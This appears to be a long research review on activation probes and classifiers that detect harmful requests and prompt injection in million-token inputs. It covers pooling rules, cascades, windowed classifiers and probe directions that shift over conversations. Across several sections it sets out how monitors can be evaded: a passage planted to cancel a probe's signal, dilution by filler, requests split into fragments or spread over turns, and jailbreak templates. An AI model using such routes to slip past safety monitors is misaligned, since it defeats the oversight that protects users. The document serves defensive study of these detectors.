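### A probe designed by automated search

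AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. One early design was a hard-max probe that learned how much weight to give each head instead of weighting them all equally.

The final design adds gates. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then computes two numbers for each token in each of several channels, a value p and a gate g, and combines them as

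u = p × ln(1 + e^g)

The second factor is always positive, so the gate can shrink or enlarge a value but can't change its sign. A value of 3 becomes about 0.05 when g is −4 and about 12 when g is 4. The probe can therefore shrink a suspicious value almost to zero unless other information in the same activation supports it.

For each channel, the probe keeps the highest u in the input and the lowest u with its sign reversed. If a channel's values are −6, 1 and 2, it keeps 2 and 6, whereas ordinary max pooling would keep only 2. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers across all channels, so strongly negative values can count as evidence for or against an attack.

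This flexibility may create a weakness. Under an ordinary hard max, adding text after a request can never lower the score. Here the final weights can be negative, so a single well-chosen passage anywhere in a long prompt might cancel the signal from the request. The published tests don't include a search for such passages.

The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts, or about 11 misses and 14 false alarms. The rolling-window probe had 7 misses and 10 false alarms, a difference too small to rank the two. On the study's overall error measure, the rolling-window probe and the AlphaEvolve probe were practically tied, with the rolling-window probe ahead in 51% of resampled comparisons.

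The two results differ as evidence about generalising from short prompts, because long prompts entered the score that guided AlphaEvolve's search. The score was each design's worst weighted error. A 1% false positive rate on ordinary short prompts counted as much as a 5% rate on long ones, or as missing half of the attacks, short or long. (The main text states that the score left out long harmless prompts, but the appendix gives them this weight.)

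The team later retrained the chosen design on short prompts, so long prompts influenced the design but not the final weights. However, the search used some long data that the team reserved for testing in the rest of the study. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, because the design also did well on public datasets with a different model. Those datasets contain no long inputs, so they can't rule out an effect on the long-input results.

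### Training on long prompts

The most direct repair is to include long prompts in the training data. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 87.88% of long attacks. When the training data included long prompts, the same design missed 1.34% and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. An attention probe can evidently learn to concentrate its weight on a short request in a million tokens.

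The rates of 1.34% and 1.17% don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231 and 812, so this probe was probably tested on a slightly different set. The long training prompts presumably came from the same process as the test prompts, which would also make the test easier for this probe than for the others.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because of memory. If each token's activation takes 8 kilobytes, as in the earlier storage example, and the 3,175 short training examples average 500 tokens, all their activations take about 13 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of a single modern accelerator chip, so the training program can load them once and reuse them in each of its 1,000 steps. Two long prompts take more space than that entire set, and 100 of them take about 800 gigabytes. The program must keep copying batches from the host's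 memory to the accelerators, which spend much of their time waiting. Kramár and colleagues had to write a custom loading system, which used the accelerators about five times more efficiently.

Only training requires extra compute, since the finished probe takes the same compute to run as any other attention probe. A company that trains one probe for a widely used model could probably afford this. The extra compute matters more during development, when a team may train 100 versions of each design or search through thousands of designs.

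Training on long inputs could also lead a probe to use length as a shortcut. If a developer adds long attacks without equally long harmless prompts, the probe may learn to treat long inputs as dangerous. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. According to the paper, an attacker could place these instructions where a probe that relies on shortcuts won't detect them.

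### How much depends on the threshold

The error rates above use the study's main weighting of errors. The stricter setting in its appendix cuts the weight of a miss to a fifth. The table compares the two settings on long prompts.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed, stricter setting | Harmless prompts flagged, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling windows, 10 heads | 3.03% | 1.23% | 9.96% | 0.37% |
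| Rolling windows, 20 heads | 5.19% | 1.0% | 14.72% | 0.37% |
| Rolling windows in training, hard max in use | 1.73% | 1.85% | 4.76% | 0.49% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 4.76% | 1.72% | 30.30% | 0.25% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 7.79% | 1.11% | 8.23% | 0.37% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | not reported | not reported |

The final AlphaEvolve probe changes most. It makes about 12 fewer false alarms on the 812 harmless prompts but misses about 59 more of the 231 attacks. It also does worse than the early AlphaEvolve design, which it beat at the original setting. Some of these changes may come from the weights rather than the threshold, because the new weighting can also change which of the 100 training runs the team selects.

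Suppose a company receives a million long prompts, of which 100 are attacks. At the original setting, the rolling-window probe with 10 heads would raise about 12,300 false alarms and miss 3 attacks. At the stricter setting, it would raise about 3,700 false alarms and miss 10 attacks. The final AlphaEvolve probe would raise about 17,200 false alarms and miss 5 attacks at the original setting, compared with 2,500 false alarms and 30 missed attacks at the stricter one. A company that refuses every flagged request might prefer the stricter setting, while one that sends flagged requests to a second detector could tolerate the extra false alarms of the original.

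### A cascade with two thresholds

In the study's cascade, the probe lets through inputs that score at or below a lower threshold and flags those at or above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a system that sends every input to Flash. They sort the inputs by probe score and reassign them to the probe from both ends of the ranking, at each step choosing the end where skipping a call to Flash adds less error. This relies on the probe being most accurate at extreme scores.

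The best setting sends about 8% of inputs to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Its overall error was lower than the probe's or Flash's alone, but the confidence intervals overlap. The team compared settings on the test data, which makes the best one look somewhat better than it would on new data.

The study puts the cascade's cost at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's. If all inputs cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The reported figure must therefore come from a setting that sends Flash fewer inputs, or mostly short ones. If it sends mostly short ones, the result would be little evidence of how the cascade handles long prompts. If the short test prompts average 500 tokens, the roughly 1,000 long ones contain about 97% of all the test tokens. A fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt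 would then cover only about 20 long ones.

A cascade also can't recover an attack that its probe scores as clearly safe. Take the mean-pooling probe from the earlier example, with a 50-token request at +4 and filler at −1. Set the lower threshold at −0.5 and the upper one at 1:

| Length of the attack (tokens) | Probe score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | Flagged by the probe |
| 300 | −0.17 | Sent to Flash |
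| 1,000 | −0.75 | Passed as harmless |
| 1,000,000 | −0.99975 | Passed as harmless |

With a single threshold of 0, the probe catches attacks of up to 250 tokens. The cascade extends this limit to 500 tokens if Flash makes no mistakes. A lower threshold of −0.99975 would send about half of the million-token attacks to Flash. It would also send 31% of harmless inputs of that length and about half of harmless 100-token inputs, which would eliminate most of the savings.

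With rolling windows, the request still scores about 4 at one million tokens, so a cascade needs a probe of this kind as its first stage. Even then, the second stage may not improve results on long prompts. Flash flags fewer long harmless prompts than the rolling-window probe (0.7% against 1.23%) but misses more long attacks (6.06% against 3.03%), so sending a long attack to Flash could turn a correct detection into a miss.

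Reading long prompts is also expensive. If one input in 1,000 has 900,000 tokens and the rest have 500, the long ones contain 64% of all tokens. Sending only the long inputs to Flash would cost nearly two thirds as much as sending everything.

### Errors that remain

The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. The training data contained only 41 such conversations, which may partly explain the miss rate.

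The probe also missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The team counted a rewritten attack as successful only if the target model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer that a version of the model without safety training gave to the original request. This rule excludes rewrites that evade the detector because they have become harmless.

Even after training on long prompts, the attention probe still missed 29.34% of the multi-turn attacks and 35.50% of the rewritten ones. Flash missed fewer, 13.51% and 20.65%, so a cascade from the probe to Flash could help if the probe's scores for these attacks fall between the two thresholds. With the stricter weighting, the rolling-window probe's miss rates rose to 39.38% and 69.61%. None of the tests placed a rewritten or multi-turn attack inside a million tokens of code.

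Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't specify which probe design or threshold Google uses, and they give no error rates from live traffic. The deployment shows that Google considers probes practical, but it isn't a separate test of any of these repairs.

### Text classifiers on overlapping windows

A separate text classifier can also avoid dilution by reading a long input in pieces. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes two open-weight classifiers with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. For long inputs, the report proposes splitting the text into overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if the classifier judges any window unsafe.

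Each window typically starts half a window after the previous one, so a short request at the end of one window lies well inside the next. With windows of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token input needs four runs of the classifier and a million-token input needs 488. The classifier processes most tokens twice, which for the smaller model takes about 3.2 billion arithmetic operations per token of input, roughly 8,500 times as many as the 46-layer probe in the earlier example. The report recommends the method mainly for monitoring that runs separately from the live response, where the user may receive an answer before the classifier finishes.

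Like max pooling, windowing makes false alarms more common as inputs grow, because each extra window is another chance of a mistake. If each window has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an input with 400 windows has a 98% chance of at least one. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports that its detector, which also scores windows, needs thresholds that take length into account. HaloGuard's smaller model has a false positive rate of 4.3% on whole prompts from English benchmarks. At that rate per window, it would flag 16% of harmless 10,000-token inputs and almost every harmless million-token input. To flag only 1% of those million-token inputs, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 49,000 windows.

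These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary text, because the benchmarks contain many difficult prompts and neighbouring windows tend to be similar, so their errors tend to occur together. The problem could be worse for some languages, since the smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages. At that rate, four independent windows would give at least one false alarm 99% of the time.

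The rolling-window probe scores almost a million windows in a long prompt, yet it flags only 1.23% of harmless long prompts. Its threshold already applies to the highest score among the many windows in each short prompt, which keeps the false alarm rate per window very low. HaloGuard's thresholds come from prompts short enough to fit in one window. A developer could instead set them using the highest score across many windows of harmless text, but HaloGuard would then miss more attacks.

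HaloGuard's training examples are at most 1,200 tokens long, less than a third of a 4,096-token window. It could therefore still miss a short harmful request surrounded by harmless text within a window, as did the safety classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested. Windows of 1,024 tokens would avoid this mismatch but require about 1,950 runs for a million-token input. The report describes how much computation the method needs but gives no error rates for long inputs.

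Separate windows also hide connections between distant passages. If an attacker defines a harmful task at the start of a document and asks the model to carry it out at the end, no window contains both parts. A probe's windows are much shorter, but the activations inside them come from a model that has already processed all the earlier text. The final request could therefore score high, depending on how well the model carries forward information from the start.

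### Tests by other groups

As of October 2026, no published study appears to repeat the Gemini test near one million tokens on a model with open weights. Processing prompts this long takes considerable resources. At 8 kilobytes per token, storing the activations for a test set the size of the Gemini one would require nearly 8 terabytes, though the developer could avoid storing them by computing the scores as the model processed each prompt.

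The original team's tests on the open model Gemma-2 9B included no long inputs. On these shorter inputs, the attention probe and both AlphaEvolve designs had a median AUROC of about 0.975, and the rolling-window probes scored slightly lower. Kramár and colleagues conclude that ordinary attention may be the best choice when a probe's training data closely resemble the inputs it will monitor.

The closest work to an independent comparison is by He and colleagues, who tested the rolling-window attention probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. In their weapons tests, with exchanges of about 3,000 tokens, it did worse than an ordinary attention probe on Llama. This suggests that the rolling window's advantage depends on length and that the design can be somewhat less accurate on shorter inputs. The result is consistent with the Gemini results, because dilution is much weaker at 3,000 tokens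 than at 900,000.

Other studies use the Gemini designs without testing long prompts. *Speculative Probing* compares its method with the hard-max probe on four classification tasks, including prompt safety. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests attention and hard-max probes on three open models and 13 safety benchmarks, but studies the effect of adding a short instruction at the end of the prompt. The team kept the instruction's length fixed so that differences in length wouldn't affect the comparison.

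In *LongPIBench* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark with long documents, most detectors either flagged nearly all inputs or missed nearly all injections. The Gemini probes also made both kinds of error, but the benchmark's detectors look for a different kind of attack, so its results can't confirm that the Gemini repairs work on other models.

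## Whether the direction itself changes as the context grows

Near one million tokens, changing the pooling rule let the Gemini probes detect most of the attacks they had missed, so the activations still contained a signal from those requests. But a long conversation or a large codebase before a request could change its activations so that a probe's original weights no longer detect it, and a different pooling rule would not fix that.

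### Three causes and a test for each

A probe can miss a harmful request in a long input because pooling dilutes the signal. The signal may also lie along a different direction from the one the developer fitted on short prompts. Or the model may never have formed the signal, for example because it failed to connect two distant parts of the input.

Suppose each activation has two entries. In short prompts, harmful tokens have the activation (4, 0) and harmless ones (−1, 0), and the probe has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0. If harmful tokens in a long input still have the activation (4, 0), they still score 4, and the detector can miss them only because of how it pools token scores. If their activation has changed to (−1, 5), they score −1, the same as harmless tokens, but a new probe with weights (0, 1) would easily separate the two. If it has changed to (−1, 0), they are identical to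 harmless tokens and no probe can distinguish them.

A developer can tell these cases apart by first scoring only the harmful span with the original weights, then refitting the weights on spans from long inputs. The third step is to train a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, on the same spans, because they may contain a signal that no weighted sum can detect. For example, if harmful tokens lie at (5, 5) and (−5, −5) and harmless ones at (5, −5) and (−5, 5), a small network can separate them, but every linear probe does badly.

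| Cause of the miss | Span scored with original weights | Refitted linear probe | More flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling dilutes the signal | High | Works | Works |
| The direction has changed | Low | Works | Works |
| The signal is no longer linear | Low | Fails | Works |
| The model has not formed the signal | Low | Fails | Fails |

Each test needs a control because a low score from the original weights doesn't show that the information is gone, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) warns. In one of the paper's experiments, the accuracy of fixed probes fell from 21–29% to 11–12% when the researchers removed only the numbering from the sentences.

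Refitting can also change more than the direction. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe caught nearly all long attacks after training on long prompts, so the signal is present at that length. But the training changed both the attention weights and the token scores, so the result doesn't show whether the original direction had moved.

A flexible probe may succeed only because it can fit almost any labels. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, tests for this by also training probes of each size on shuffled labels. Extra capacity counts as evidence only if it helps more with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports that two kinds of nonlinear probe on a vision model had the same trouble with the most intense cases as a linear one, which suggests that the model itself represents those cases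 poorly.

### Requests inside jailbreak templates

Doda (2026) ran similar tests on jailbreaks in *Before the Last Token*. The probes read the last prompt token in three open 7B and 8B models and were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. They caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but when Doda put the same requests inside jailbreak templates, detection fell to 72% on Llama, 87% on Mistral and 64% on OLMo. Because the probes read a single token, averaging over tokens can't explain the drop.

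Doda then ran the same probes over every token. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the template, and the probe flagged the request's tokens in all 279. This suggests that the signal was present but had faded by the last token. However, the probes also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in these prompts averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the last token. Only a comparison with harmless requests in the same templates would show whether the probe detects harm at the request's tokens.

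The evidence for a change of direction is somewhat better. Each probe first projects an activation onto 64 learned directions and discards everything outside the space they span. Doda took the difference between the mean activations of two groups of prompts and measured what share of its squared length falls inside that space. The share was 9% to 13% for plain harmful and harmless prompts, but 2.4% to 3.5% for missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which is not far above the 1.6% expected for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. The probes therefore discard most of what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts, though some of that difference must come from the wording of the templates.

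Increasing the number of directions from 64 to 1,024 raised detection to 78% on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral and lowered it to 56% on OLMo. This doesn't mean that the signal is missing, because the wider probes learned from the same plain prompts, which contain no information about templates. A proper capacity test would train them on the kind of input that causes the failures.

A model of the whole sequence of activations, trained on the same data, caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed. It also flagged only 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the original probes. But its score is a per-token average, so long filler would probably dilute it.

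### Directions that reverse during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that context can reverse a direction. The researchers studied factuality and, more briefly, ethics, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

The team presented yes/no questions to the model, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. Logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, gave a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. The team summarised the separation as

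margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the incorrect one. A negative margin means that incorrect answers score higher overall.

In the first experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two sample questions with wrong answers followed. After these three exchanges, the margin on new general questions was negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. The probes may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true, so the team added opposite-day examples to the training data for the later factuality experiments.

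Even the improved direction reversed in two role-play conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Margins became negative for questions about each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for general questions. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell mostly on the topic questions, from 86% to 36% for consciousness and from 78% to 0% for chakras, compared with a drop from 99% to 95% on general questions in both conversations.

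Gemma had not written its side of these conversations, but the result was similar when the team repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims partly restored the margin on chakra questions.

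Length alone doesn't explain these reversals. Three short exchanges about opposite day reversed the margin, while a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, requested at ten pages, barely changed it. A story about a conscious language model changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the role-play conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing.

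The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The opposite-day reversal also occurred in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the team could not test the longer role-plays on it.

The team also tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations and observing how the output changes. They fitted a new direction for this at the token just before the answer. Adding it made the model more likely to answer "Yes" both with no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation. After the chakra conversation, it made "No" more likely on the chakra questions. The same intervention can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts, but these tests don't show that the factuality direction from the main experiments controls the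 answers.

### How far this applies to harmful intent

Lampinen and colleagues' probes score the model's own answers, which role-play is meant to change, whereas a probe for harmful intent scores what the user wrote. A request pasted into a million tokens of code is probably more like the general questions, whose scores held up, than the role-play questions. An attack that builds up a fictional role over many turns is more like the conversations that reversed the direction.

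Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied attacks of this second kind. They ran three automated attack methods, with up to ten turns per conversation, against three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed one harmfulness direction from goals presented alone, one from the same goals after harmless filler turns, and one from the final turns of complete attacks and harmless dialogues. They computed all three directions at the last token of the user's message.

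The direction fitted on complete attacks separated harmful from harmless conversations best, and its AUROC rose from early turns to late ones. Removing the earlier turns or merging the conversation into a single message generally reduced AUROC. Context therefore seems to add to the signal in these attacks, while a direction fitted on single prompts captures less of it. These results fit a change in the signal's direction better than an absence of signal.

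However, Husieva and Alvarez point out that the harmful goal may be more explicit in later turns, which could explain the increase without any effect of length. The direction from complete attacks could also partly reflect the writing style of the attack software.

Directions from different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Yet a direction from one method often worked moderately well on another, which is possible because harmful activations can differ from harmless ones in many ways. For example, if harmful activations are higher by 5 in each of two entries, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the two groups, even though their cosine similarity is 0.

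Stable geometry doesn't guarantee good detection either. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026), activation strength within a fixed subspace stayed constant across turns, but the classes became harder to separate in that subspace in two of three models.

Scores can also drift while a direction still separates the two classes. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models over ten turns. After the first turn, the probes still separated high from low states in all 32 combinations of model and concept. But the wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10, and by only 0.17 between turns 2 and 10. If harmfulness scores drift in the same way, a threshold set on single-turn prompts would be wrong for most of a conversation, even though the direction still worked.

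Directions may also stabilize as a conversation continues. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate classifier for agreement at each turn and found that their directions became more similar in later turns.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A detector that seems to measure harmfulness may instead measure whether the model is about to refuse. Both signals separate ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, because models usually refuse the harmful ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining cases where the model wrongly accepts a harmful instruction or wrongly refuses a harmless one.

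Three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represented instructions differently depending on the token position. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful instructions that the models accepted resembled other harmful instructions. At the last token of the chat template, a few tokens later, they resembled accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless instructions resembled other harmless instructions at the first position and refused harmful ones at the second. Removing the template tokens that follow the instruction lowered the models' refusal rates on harmful requests from 96–100% to 59–85%.

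Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. They defined the refusal direction as the difference between the average activations for refused and accepted instructions at the last template token. On Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

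Adding either direction to the activations of harmless instructions could make the models refuse. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. To tell the two apart, the team asked the models whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed the answer from the normal "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful instructions changed "Certainly" to "No".

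The team added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all tokens because it otherwise had little effect. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, but the opposite answers are still good evidence that the directions play different roles.

This difference matters because a jailbreak succeeds by preventing a refusal. Suppose a plain harmful request scores 4 on both the refusal and harmfulness directions, and each detector flags scores above 2. If a jailbreak lowers the refusal score to −1 but the harmfulness score only to 3, the refusal detector misses it and the harmfulness detector still flags it. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in some jailbreaks that used templates or optimised strings of characters. Some persuasive rewrites also lowered the harmfulness score, so a detector built on harmfulness can fail too.

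The detector Latent Guard compares each instruction with the average harmful and harmless activations. It caught 42% to 75% of successful persuasion attacks, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18%. It did much worse on unfamiliar material, such as a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from that dataset, such as 50 sexual texts, raised the range to 83% to 95%. One likely reason for the poor initial results is that the harmfulness direction varies by subject. On Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions.

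The refusal signal also depends strongly on position. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, fitted separate probes at 20 points in the prompt to predict whether four reasoning models would eventually refuse. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. Because each position had its own probe, the weak signal before the end can't be explained by a single fixed direction that stopped working. For such a detector, pooling over the whole prompt would mostly add tokens that carry little information about refusal.

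More text can also weaken the signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that the refusal component of harmful requests shrinks as a model's reasoning gets longer. Changes in behaviour are less consistent. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks for AI agents and found that some models refused more often while others refused less. The study measured refusals rather than activations, but a detector that follows the model's tendency to refuse could become similarly unpredictable.

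### Measurements by position and length

Few studies measure harmfulness scores by token position or context length. As of October 2026, no published study appears to test the same harmful request in steadily longer harmless contexts, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The closest test is Husieva and Alvarez's condition with harmless filler, which covers at most ten turns.

Most related work compares layers rather than context lengths. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), for example, measures only the last token. On Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between harmful prompts and the harm direction is near zero in the first eight or so layers and rises to about 0.4 or more by the last layer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) shows scores for individual tokens, and in an example about employment scams, the high scores tend to fall on manipulative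 phrases and scam-related keywords. This suggests that the signal stays near the harmful span, but the probe may be responding to the keywords themselves.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked probe scores through the reasoning of seven models. Their probes are small neural networks that predict whether the final response will be harmful, so they don't directly measure the intent of the request. Reading the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for average pooling and 0.93 for the entry-by-entry maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the last-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. With fluctuations that large, a difference between single-token scores before and after adding filler could easily be ordinary variation rather than an effect of length.

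## How to measure robustness to input length

To separate an effect of length from ordinary variation, a researcher has to lengthen the input and keep everything else the same. Two studies have done this with language models. They evaluated the models' answers rather than their activations, but a test for probes can borrow from both designs.

### Finding harmful sentences in a long list

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They built each list from randomly drawn sentences in collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, so they could control its length, the share of harmful sentences and their position. The lists had 600 to 6,000 tokens (up to 30,000 for two of the models)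 and were 5% to 50% harmful. They used 128 random lists for each setting.

When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that are harmful, also fell, but this is weaker evidence that longer input hurts detection, because adding harmless sentences can lower precision even if the model treats each sentence as before. Suppose a model flags 80% of harmful sentences and 10% of harmless ones. If 10 of 20 sentences are harmful, 8 of its 9 flags are correct. If 10 of 200 are harmful, only 8 of its 27 flags are correct.

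In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning and worst when they came at the end, although Mistral did slightly better with them in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three collections. All three models recognised explicit harm more reliably than implied harm.

The models often listed about the right number of harmful sentences even when they listed the wrong ones. A detector that only has to decide whether an input contains any harm might therefore lose less accuracy than these results suggest. However, harm can be much sparser than in these input lists, where the smallest harmful share was 5%. A 50-token request in a million tokens is a share one thousandth as large.

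### Harm spread over fragments

A harmful request can be spread across an input. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) prepared four versions of each of 100 AdvBench requests. One version keeps the request whole, and the others split it into two, three or four fragments, none of which states the full request. They placed the whole request or its fragments at random positions in text from books and ended every input with the same neutral question, which asks the model to put the facts together. With three context lengths, this gives 1,200 inputs.

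The team ran 15 models and counted an answer as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the highest score for fulfilling the harmful request. The table shows the average share of safe answers.

| Context | Whole request | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

On average, splitting the request reduced the rate of safe answers much more than adding text did, and nearly all of the effect of length appeared by 16,000 tokens. But the trends differed between models. On fragmented requests, GPT-oss-120b's rate of safe answers fell from 91% with no added text to 58% and then 40% as more text was added, while Qwen3-next-80b's rose from 44% to 64% and then fell to 60%. Testing either model alone would have led to a misleading conclusion about length.

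A model that fails to find the fragments also counts as safe, so Fu and colleagues ran a control with harmless procedures split in the same way. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of these procedures at every length. On harmful requests split into four fragments, its share of safe answers fell from 86% with no added text to 40% at 64,000 tokens. The model could evidently combine the fragments, but often didn't refuse the harmful request they formed.

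These results suggest a limit for any detector that examines one window at a time. In 161 of the 300 fragmented requests, a second judge model found a warning sign in at least one fragment. It found none in the other 139, so a text classifier that reads each fragment in a separate window would have nothing to detect in those requests.

A rolling-window probe could still catch fragmented requests if the model has connected the fragments by the time it reaches the final question. But the model may connect them only later, while it reasons about its answer. With GPT-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens, the share of safe answers on fragmented requests rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort. If the model recognizes the harm only while reasoning, a probe that reads only the input will miss it.

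Fu and colleagues didn't measure activations, so it remains open whether a probe responds to what the model infers from separate fragments. A developer could test this by scoring each fragment alone, then scoring the fragments and the final question together in one input. If only the combined input scores high, the probe is responding to something the model has inferred.

### Harm spread over turns

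An attacker can also spread a request over several turns of a conversation. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) tested text classifiers on attacks that the researchers had spread this way. Classifiers that read one turn at a time reached an F1 score of at most 0.26 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). A classifier that read three consecutive turns did better, but worse than the detector the researchers built for the task.

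One proposed answer is to track how a probe's readings change from turn to turn. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, adds five numbers that summarise this trajectory, which raised detection of multi-turn prompt injection from 76.2% to 93.8% on held-out synthetic conversations. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a guardrail against privacy violations, uses the change in activation between successive turns, which it calls activation velocity:

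v_t = (a_t − a_(t−1)) / Δt

Here a_t is the activation after the model has processed the conversation up to turn t. If a probe's scores over four turns are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, they never reach a threshold of 2.5, but the steady rise could be a warning. A harmless conversation about network security might stay at 2.0 throughout.

Length can also confound detectors that use the trajectory of a score across a conversation. Suppose random variation moves the score by 0.3 from one turn to the next, whether or not the conversation is harmful. The total movement is 0.6 after three turns and 2.7 after ten. If the attacks in a test set have ten turns and the harmless conversations have three, total movement separates them perfectly without detecting any harm. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) addresses this in its theoretical analysis, which treats the length of a conversation's path separately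 from its shape.

Truncation can also distort such tests. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares classifying a whole conversation with classifying each turn. Its classifier reads at most 512 tokens, so for longer conversations the "whole conversation" condition leaves out everything after the first 512 tokens.

### A test for probes

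The developer should choose the probe's weights, pooling rule and threshold on short prompts, then keep them fixed when testing longer ones. A second threshold, set separately at each length to flag 1% of harmless inputs, helps to interpret failures. If the second threshold works at 100,000 tokens where the original fails, the scores have shifted but still separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

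Each long test input then needs three versions built on the same filler:

| Input | What a flag means |
|---|---|
| Filler alone | False alarm caused by the filler |
| Filler with a harmless request on the same topic | False alarm caused by the filler, the topic or the form of the request |
| Filler with the harmful request | Correct detection, if the other two versions are not flagged |

Both requests should also go through the probe without filler. An attack that the probe misses even alone is not evidence about length.

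*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* tested probes on six open models acting as agents, using tools such as email on a user's behalf. The probes had to detect tool outputs that contained an attacker's instructions. In the usual evaluation, their AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. When the researchers removed the attack from the same conversations, the probes still flagged a median of 80% of them. When harmless text replaced the attack in the same formatting, the probes flagged 98%.

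Adding matched harmless examples to the training data and using a different fitting method cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications seen in training. The retrained probes still caught nearly all attacks there, even without the special formatting. In applications not seen in training, they caught only 58% of the unformatted attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the original probes. Robustness results therefore need to include both the false positive rate and the rate of missed attacks.

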